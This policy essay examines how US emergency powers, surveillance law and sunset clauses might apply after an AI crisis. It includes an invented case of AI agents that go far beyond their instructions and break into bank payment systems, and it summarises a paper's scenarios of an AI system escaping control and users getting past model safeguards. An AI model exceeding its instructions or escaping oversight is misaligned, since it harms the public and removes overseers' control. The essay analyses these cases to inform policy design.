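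The NSA has distinguished between storing messages and acquiring them, but that distinction is much harder to defend once an AI model has read and summarized them all. After an AI attack, a government could sharply expand surveillance by having a model read messages it already stores, without collecting anything new and so without asking Congress for a new law.

### Other precedents

September 11 is the best-known American emergency of recent decades, but other crises led to quite different outcomes.

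After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal asking for $700 billion and the power to make decisions that no court could review. The House rejected a longer bill on September 29, stock prices plunged, and Congress passed a revised version four days later. The power to commit new money ended in October 2010, as the law provided. The lasting response was to regulate the industry that had caused the crisis, through a broader law passed in July 2010 that created permanent institutions, including a consumer protection bureau. The response to an AI failure could easily follow this course, because the public would again have companies to blame.

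COVID-19 produced the fastest rollback. Schwab's *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (2026) describes how all fifty governors used sweeping emergency measures and many legislatures then stripped governors of powers that had built up over generations. In 2021 alone, legislators in 45 states proposed more than 300 measures to limit those powers, according to Reason's *The Lockdown Showdown* (2022). Congress ended the COVID national emergency in April 2023, after three years, while the September 11 emergency continued. School and church closures affected nearly everybody, but few people could tell that the government had their phone records. This contrast suggests that people roll back the burdens they feel, although the two crises differed in many other ways.

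The closest match for an AI accident may be Three Mile Island. In March 1979 a stuck valve, confusing instruments and mistakes by operators led to a partial meltdown at a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody. President Carter appointed a commission that criticized the operators, the industry and the regulator. The government paused new licenses and tightened its rules, and the industry set up its own inspection institute. Regulators did not approve construction of a new reactor until 2012, though rising costs had already led utilities to cancel orders before the accident. Treating an accident as a product failure can restrict a technology for decades without giving the government new power to watch the public.

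### The worry that the response would be too weak

Schwab calls the reaction against governors a shortsighted overcorrection that leaves states less able to handle the next crisis. Some writers fear similar weakness on AI. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) pointed out in April that state rules in California and New York concern routine oversight, and that nobody had proposed legislation, institutions or protocols for the moment a crisis hits. A bill drafted later in the year would partly fill that gap by letting the commerce secretary halt a model by emergency order, but it is not law, and halting a model would not restore a power grid that an attack had already shut down.

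Politics could also block a response. In 2001 the president and Congress both wanted new powers. The Congress that takes office in January 2027 wants stricter AI rules than the president does. Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* that Congress's bills will have to survive the president's veto. An attack might end that disagreement, or it might equally lead each party to explain the event by blaming the other.

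Fear of overreaction can leave a government unprepared. An essay in Just Security on the 25th anniversary credits the Bush administration with fixing faults that had made the attacks possible, including weak airport security and badly organized intelligence. In the Soufan Center's book, Aaron Zelin argues against a "boom-and-bust cycle" in counterterrorism, because Congress can restore a budget in a year but not lost expertise. A government can also overreact and underreact at once, for example by collecting too much information about ordinary people while leaving the banks' software unrepaired.

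### A hypothetical: five days without payments

The following case is invented. On a Monday in February 2027, AI agents break into the systems that American banks use to pay one another, and payments stop until Saturday. The network that carries most wages and regular bills handled 33.6 billion payments in 2024, or about 134 million each business day, so a five-day stoppage would delay roughly 670 million. Investigators learn that the agents were running on an American company's model. An unidentified person abroad had told them to make money, and they went much further than their instructions.

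If the government framed the incident as an attack, the president would declare a national emergency. Because the threat comes largely from abroad, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would let the Treasury freeze the assets of foreign suspects. If the president also proclaimed a threat of war, the Communications Act would let him take over or close wire communications facilities, which might include parts of the internet. The Commerce Department would use export controls to make the developer withdraw its model, and the FBI and the NSA would look for the person behind the agents.

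An ordinary FISA wiretap would be difficult, because a criminal working for himself may be neither a foreign power nor its agent, and AI agents with nobody behind them would not qualify. Section 702 has no such requirement, but the court's approval of it expires on March 17, a month after the attack. Suppose Congress has still not renewed the law. The invented senator from earlier, who would lose 100 points if voters blamed her for an attack, now puts the chance of another one at 20 percent instead of 5, so her expected loss from letting the power end is 0.20 × 100 = 20 points. Renewing cost her 8 points even after a scandal, so she votes to renew and is unlikely to insist on a warrant rule.

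Military action would depend on who gets the blame. A 2018 defense law allows Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, to respond abroad to a sustained campaign of cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, but it does not mention criminals. Officials who wanted to strike back would be tempted to connect the suspect to one of those governments, much as Tenet's 2003 finding about Iraq brought Iraq within Stellar Wind.

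If officials treated an AI attack on banks as a product failure, bank regulators would take the lead on the banks. Since 2022, banks have had to report serious computer incidents within 36 hours. The regulators can inspect companies that provide certain services to banks, but this power does not cover a developer whose model attacked the banks. The Federal Trade Commission could investigate whether the developer treated consumers unfairly or deceived them about safety. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offense of this kind, but it can impose an order that typically lasts 20 years.

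Shops and workers sue the developer, and many lose, because American courts generally refuse to award damages for negligence when the only harm is lost money. Prosecutors also struggle, because the main federal hacking law requires intent and the developer never meant its model to break into a bank. Congress then faces pressure to make developers liable for what their models do, as the SAFE AI Act would. The government also lacks an obvious body to establish what happened. It had a Cyber Safety Review Board, loosely modeled on the agency that investigates plane crashes, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members in January 2025.

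| | Attack | Product failure |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | President, FBI, NSA, Treasury, Commerce Department | Bank regulators, Federal Trade Commission, courts |
| Main laws | Emergency powers, export controls, Section 702 | Consumer protection, banking and liability law |
| What officials need before acting | A declaration or an order | An investigation and evidence |
| Who bears the measures | Foreign suspects, the people they communicate with, users of the model | The developer and the banks |
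| What the public can see | Little of the surveillance | Most lawsuits and final orders |
| When the measures end | Often only when a president or Congress acts | With a judgment, or after a fixed term |
| Main gap | AI agents with nobody behind them | Losses of money alone |

The government would probably use both sets of laws, but how it framed the attack would determine which came first and who paid. Many cyber insurance policies exclude attacks by foreign states, so a presidential speech blaming one could leave businesses without cover. A federal program shares insurers' losses from terrorism. Congress created it in 2002 as a temporary response to September 11 and had extended it four times by 2019. The program applies only if one or more individuals acted to coerce the public or influence the government, so it would not cover an attack by a thief and probably would not cover one by an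 AI agent.

The developer would benefit if the country saw the event as an enemy attack, because it could then present itself as another victim and offer to help the security agencies. The businesses that lost a week's income would have more to gain from calling the AI a defective product.

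## Writing AI emergency powers that end

After an attack like the hypothetical one on the banks, Congress would probably write a new law within weeks, as it did in 2001, and it could put an end date on the powers it grants. End dates helped narrow the phone records program in 2015 and ended the wider business records power in 2020. But surveillance under Section 702 continued after its statute expired, and the authorization of force and the rules on national security letters never had end dates. A drafter in 2027 would need to know why some end dates worked better than others.

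### How an end date changes the vote

A sunset clause matters more in the United States than in most countries because of *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 Supreme Court ruling that Congress can take back a power only by passing a new law, which the president may veto. Ending a permanent power that the president wants to keep therefore takes two-thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A majority of either house can end an expiring power by refusing to renew it, and in practice 41 senators can block renewal by refusing to end debate.

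Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, uses the 2002 authorization of the Iraq war to test the effect of a sunset provision. In 2021 the House voted 268 to 161 to repeal the authorization, but the Senate never voted, so it stayed in force. If it had been up for renewal that year, the same House vote would have ended it, but members might not have voted the same way. Hardly anyone still relied on the authorization, so voting to repeal it carried little political risk. If members vote to avoid blame, they would be more cautious when their vote would actually end an authorization.

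Lauenroth's point about wording is more useful to a drafter. Officials can stretch the definition of an enemy much more easily than they can stretch a date. In 2001, members of Congress believed they had confined the war by defining the enemy in the law that authorized it. Presidents have since cited that law nearly forty times, for operations in places as far apart as Niger and Yemen. Officials will be able to stretch terms like "frontier model" in an AI law in the same way.

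End dates also make officials explain themselves. John Finn, whose 2010 study of antiterrorism sunsets Lauenroth draws on, argued that end dates spread a decision over time and bring the executive into the debate. Lauenroth counted five articles on the website Lawfare with "Section 702" in the title in 2018, just after a renewal, and 27 in 2023, as the next deadline approached. The government also declassified an unprecedented number of documents about the program in 2023. Lauenroth also credits the deadlines with the new limits of 2018 and 2024. But by the end of 2022 the FBI had never obtained the court order that was the 2018 law's main safeguard, so the deadlines seem to have produced debate more reliably than effective limits.

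### Renewals in other countries

Foreign experience is less encouraging. Blackbourn (2016), in *Do sunset clauses work?*, found that sunsets in British and Australian antiterrorism laws had rarely ended the measures, and concluded that parliaments mainly used them to ensure that they reviewed hasty laws. Those reviews were often brief. According to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*, 13 members of the House of Commons attended the first debate, in 2006, on renewing control orders, which restricted the movements and contacts of terrorism suspects. In 2016 a committee spent 32 minutes on the milder measures that had replaced those orders. PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016) reported that the full House then extended them for five years without debate. One member of the committee complained that nobody had told him how the measures had worked.

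A sunset clause can even make a bad law easier to pass, because doubtful legislators tell themselves the law is only temporary. McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2013), in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, record the criticism that these clauses are the "spoonful of sugar" that helps bad legislation pass. Lauenroth replies that legislatures overreach just as often in permanent laws. This weakens the claim that sunset clauses cause overreach, but they could still help some doubtful bills pass.

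Sunset clauses have sometimes worked. The Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish certain criticisms of the government, expired on schedule on March 3, 1801, the last day of John Adams's presidency, according to Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament*. In 2007 Canada let two powers lapse after five years, one that let the authorities compel witnesses to answer questions about terrorism and one that let police arrest suspects preventively. Prosecutors went on bringing terrorism cases without them, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca. Parliament restored both powers in 2013, but the lapse made the government argue for them again.

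Australia took 17 years to abolish a detention power that its domestic intelligence agency never used. In 2003 its parliament let the agency compel people to answer questions and detain them during questioning. AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) predicted that politics would decide the next renewal and that the official review would hardly matter. Parliament did extend the powers again, but in 2020 it abolished the detention power and widened the questioning power.

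*Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) concludes that a sunset clause works only if it is clearly drafted and comes with a serious review, for instance by an independent reviewer who reports to the legislature. The British debates support this conclusion. However, *The Impact of Post-Enactment Review on Anti-Terrorism Laws* (Lynch, 2012) compared reviews in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and found that they often had only muted success.

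### Britain's detention power

Three months after September 11, Britain's Parliament let the home secretary detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial if he could not deport them. This power had more checks on it than any power in the PATRIOT Act. It would lapse after 15 months unless Parliament renewed it for another year, and it could not continue past November 2006 without a new law. An independent reviewer, the lawyer Lord Carlile, examined how ministers used it. A committee of senior politicians with access to secret information had to review the whole law within two years. Any section the committee named would lapse six months later unless both houses debated the committee's report.

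The annual renewals achieved little. Only four members of the House of Lords spoke in the 2003 debate, including the minister proposing the renewal. Lord Carlile found that the home secretary had used the detention power properly. In December 2003, however, the committee recommended replacing the power. It also named the entire Act, which forced a debate in both houses, but the government renewed the power anyway.

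The courts changed the outcome. In December 2004 Britain's highest court ruled eight to one that the power was incompatible with European human rights law, because it was disproportionate and applied only to foreigners. British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so the ruling did not free anyone. But the power was due to expire in March 2005, and ministers let it lapse rather than ask Parliament to renew something the judges had just condemned. Similarly, in 2015 an American court ruled against the bulk collection of phone records less than four weeks before the legal authority for it was due to expire.

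After a little over three years, Parliament replaced detention, the harshest power, with control orders. These were milder and could impose curfews and electronic tags, but they covered more people because they applied to British citizens as well as foreigners.

Britain has kept its independent reviewer, who holds no government post, reads secret files and writes reports that ministers must lay before Parliament. John Ip, a New Zealand law professor who published a study of sunset clauses in counterterrorism laws in 2013, wants his country to copy the office. In the University of Auckland's *Counterterrorism watchdog needed* (2025), he argues that such laws are rarely repealed. IRPP's *Fixing the deficiencies in parliamentary review of anti-terrorism law* adds that regular reports keep a law in public view. A single reviewer costs little and can work quickly, but the post can be left vacant,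 as it was for about seven months from October 2018.

### Rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, proposed a stronger kind of sunset in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). After a major attack, the president could use emergency powers alone for a week or two. Congress could then approve the emergency by a simple majority for about two months. Further two-month extensions would need majorities of 60 percent, then 70, and finally 80. Ackerman would also give the opposition most seats on the committees overseeing the emergency.

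| Time since Congress first approved the emergency | Share needed | House votes (of 435) | Senate votes (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | More than half | 218 | 51 |
| 2 months | 60% | 261 | 60 |
| 4 months | 70% | 305 | 70 |
| 6 months, and every 2 months after that | 80% | 348 | 80 |

If both houses had to reach these totals, 21 senators or 88 representatives could end the emergency after six months. Votes on the PATRIOT Act give a rough idea of the effect. In October 2001, 84 percent of the representatives voting and 99 percent of the senators supported it, enough for the highest step. In December 2005 the renewal won 59 percent in the House, too few even for the 60 percent step. The extension of May 2011 won 62 percent in the House and 76 percent in the Senate. The rule would therefore have done little to limit emergency powers in the first months, when fear was high, but would have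 become strict as support fell. It would also stop one party from prolonging an emergency alone, since neither party normally holds 60 percent of both houses.

David Cole, a civil liberties lawyer, objected mainly to the powers Ackerman would allow during an emergency, which included detaining people for weeks without evidence against them. He also thought Ackerman trusted politicians too much and courts too little. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge, two other constitutional scholars, doubted that any formula could keep emergencies separate from ordinary law. Ackerman answered that the realistic alternative was worse, because a president who calls the response a war can claim powers with no time limit, and judges usually defer until the danger has passed.

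The American record supports both sides. The authorization of force has lasted 25 years, as Ackerman feared. But Congress put Section 702 in ordinary law, so his rule requiring rising majorities would not have applied to it. If the rule were only a statute, a later Congress could also repeal it by a simple majority. South Africa avoided that problem by putting a milder version in its constitution. Every extension after the first needs 60 percent of the National Assembly.

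The rule would suit the authority to monitor everyone who rents computing power better than the authority to inspect AI companies. It should be hard for a government to keep monitoring all those customers for long, but 21 senators should not be able to stop routine inspections.

### Closing the other exits

Officials who lose one power, or dislike its limits, often look for another. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 expired after two years and gave the House of Commons a vote every six months, but ministers imposed the lockdowns mostly under a 1984 public health law that had no expiry date. They also chose not to use a 2004 emergency law that would have required Parliament to approve their rules within seven days and ended the rules after 30. American officials could likewise avoid the limits of an AI emergency law by using the export and procurement laws they used against Anthropic. An AI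 emergency law should therefore include a clause making it the only authority for the actions it covers, as Congress tried to ensure for wiretaps in 1978. Such a clause would not stop a president determined to ignore it, as Bush ignored the 1978 law, but it would give the courts a clear rule to apply.

**Publishing the law.** The USA FREEDOM Act's publication rule covers the FISA court's opinions but not the Justice Department's, so it would not have revealed John Yoo's reasoning for Stellar Wind. Publication deadlines also have little effect if nothing happens when officials miss them, as they did in September 2026. A law could bar the government from relying on a legal interpretation for more than 30 days unless it has published the interpretation with technical secrets removed. The test for identifying a dangerous model could stay secret, while the public could still learn whom the law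 covers and what officials may order.

**An opposing lawyer.** The FISA court's judges may decide that an outside advocate is unnecessary, and the 2015 law gave advocates no right to appeal. A company ordered to withdraw an AI model knows about the order and can hire its own lawyers, but people whose chats or computer use the government is monitoring cannot object because they do not know about it. A law that allows such monitoring should give them an advocate in every case and let the advocate appeal.

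AI emergency powers should have a watchdog that no single official can disable by firing its members. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has lacked a quorum since the president fired its Democratic members. After the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on independent agencies, Congress probably cannot prevent such firings by requiring good cause for dismissal. It could instead assign oversight to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The head of that office serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. Under a 1986 Supreme Court decision, such an officer may not carry out the laws, but he may investigate and report, which is most of what the board did.

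Congress could also suspend the power whenever the watchdog board has lacked a quorum for 60 days. A president who wanted the power would then have to keep the board staffed. He could still fill it with loyalists, so the opposition's leaders should choose some of the members. A Senate minority could also suspend a useful power by delaying confirmations, so temporary replacements would have to count toward the quorum.

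Transition clauses have kept surveillance going for months under Section 702 and indefinitely under Section 215. Investigators need time to finish urgent cases after a law expires, but they don't need to add new targets. A better clause would cover only cases open on the law's last day, forbid new targets and end after 60 days, though a judge could extend individual cases. An order halting an AI model should lapse in the same way, unless a court finds that the model is still dangerous.

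### What the AI proposals contain

Writers on AI emergencies have thought much more about how a government should start acting than about how it should stop. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes three hypothetical emergencies: an AI system escapes control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, and users get past a model's safeguards to build biological weapons. In the first scenario, a company's new system speeds up its AI research tenfold, and some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in government to call. The paper therefore recommends regular interviews between government officials and staff, a hotline run by people who understand AI, and government auditors inside the companies. It also recommends regular drills and response plans with "triggers" for when to activate them.

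None of the plan's ten recommendations includes an end date. Most do not need one, since a hotline or a drill gives officials little power over anyone. An end date matters more for the auditors, who would have privileged access to a company's secrets. Parts of the plan have since moved forward. A bill now in Congress would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and the White House task force has told developers to report incidents.

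Zhang, Kodama and colleagues take a similar approach in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026; first appeared in 2025). China divides its emergency work into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. The paper proposes that developers write down in advance which dangerous abilities would trigger which precautions, then test their models for those abilities before release. A company might have to restrict access once a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Companies would audit themselves under government supervision. The paper acknowledges that self-auditing can lead to underreporting and that government systems can become rigid.

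The paper explains what happens when a model becomes dangerous enough to cross one of those thresholds, but not how a restriction would end if defenses improved, for instance once laboratories screened every order for dangerous genetic material. A law based on such thresholds should include a test for lifting each measure as well as one for imposing it.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI come closest to addressing the concern about lasting powers. They want the government to prepare to regulate AI without yet regulating much. It would collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models and hire experts, at almost any cost to the taxpayer. They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers because a president could abuse them. They cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, but concede that a government might need to take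 exactly those actions in a real emergency.

That restraint is wise in quiet times, but it means Congress will have no careful draft after an attack, when others will have their own drafts ready. The main outside check on them is oversight by Congress and the White House, and the White House cannot be expected to restrain itself.

Winter and Bullock also want agencies, rather than Congress, to define which models a law covers. A vetoed California bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run reportedly cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock are right that a fixed definition becomes outdated. But the authorization of force shows that officials can stretch a loose definition to cover things Congress never considered. A flexible definition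 with a firm end date would address both problems, because Congress would regularly see how much the definition had changed.

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), a study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, surveyed 24 American specialists on which measures might work. The survey ran in three rounds in January and February 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which participants reconsider their answers after seeing the group's. Of 11 kinds of measure, the specialists gave the highest ratings to rewards for finding and disclosing risks and to voluntary safety standards. They gave the lowest to mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors. They thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years.

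The experts answered more than a year before the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and they were judging ordinary policy, not what Congress might do after a disaster. Their doubts about strict rules are still a warning to drafters, because a law passed in a panic could consist mostly of the measures these experts trusted least.

| Proposal | End date | Trigger | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
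| Wasil and colleagues | No | Yes, for response plans | On companies, by government auditors |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Yes, dangerous abilities | On companies, by government |
| Winter and Bullock | No, but no wider emergency powers | Yes, conditional rules | On agencies, by Congress and the White House |
| Romanosky and colleagues | Not a draft law | None proposed | Experts rated mandatory audits poorly |

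### If the danger lasts

The best argument against automatic expiry is that AI may stay dangerous. Fear of another September 11 faded partly because no attack of that size followed, but a model that can break into banks will not become harmless after two years. If Congress were deadlocked when the law expired, the government could lose its power to halt a model just as a more capable one appeared. Expiry dates also let small groups use renewal as leverage in unrelated disputes. They make hiring harder too, because few experts will leave a well-paid job for an agency that might close next year. Winter and Bullock point out that building such expertise takes years.

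A law on AI emergencies can separate permanent duties from temporary emergency powers. Companies could have a permanent duty to report serious incidents, protect their models from theft and allow safety tests, with ordinary courts settling disputes. Inspectors could have permanent jobs too. Only the powers that bypass normal safeguards would expire, such as the power to halt a model before any hearing or to monitor its users without a warrant.

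The exceptional powers could also shrink on the expiry date instead of disappearing. For example, a law might let the commerce secretary halt a model on his own authority for the first year. If Congress did not renew that power, he could still halt models but would have to persuade a judge within 48 hours. The country would keep some protection, and members of Congress could vote against renewal with less fear.

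The invented senator loses 2 points by renewing a power and would lose 100 if she let it lapse completely and an attack followed, so she renews whenever she puts the chance of an attack above 2 percent. If the judge's procedure remained after the lapse, voters might blame her only a quarter as much, so she would lose 25 points. She would then renew only if she put the chance above 8 percent, because 0.08 × 25 = 2. She would still renew at the 20 percent she feared after the attack on the banks, but at 5 percent, in a calmer year, she would let the exceptional power lapse.

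Congress would also need a guaranteed vote. The law could require the Government Accountability Office to report, 90 days before each deadline, on how officials had used the power and what it had achieved. Both houses would then have to vote on renewal separately from any defense bill, and party leaders could not block the vote. If the danger had lasted, supporters would have recent evidence for renewing the power.
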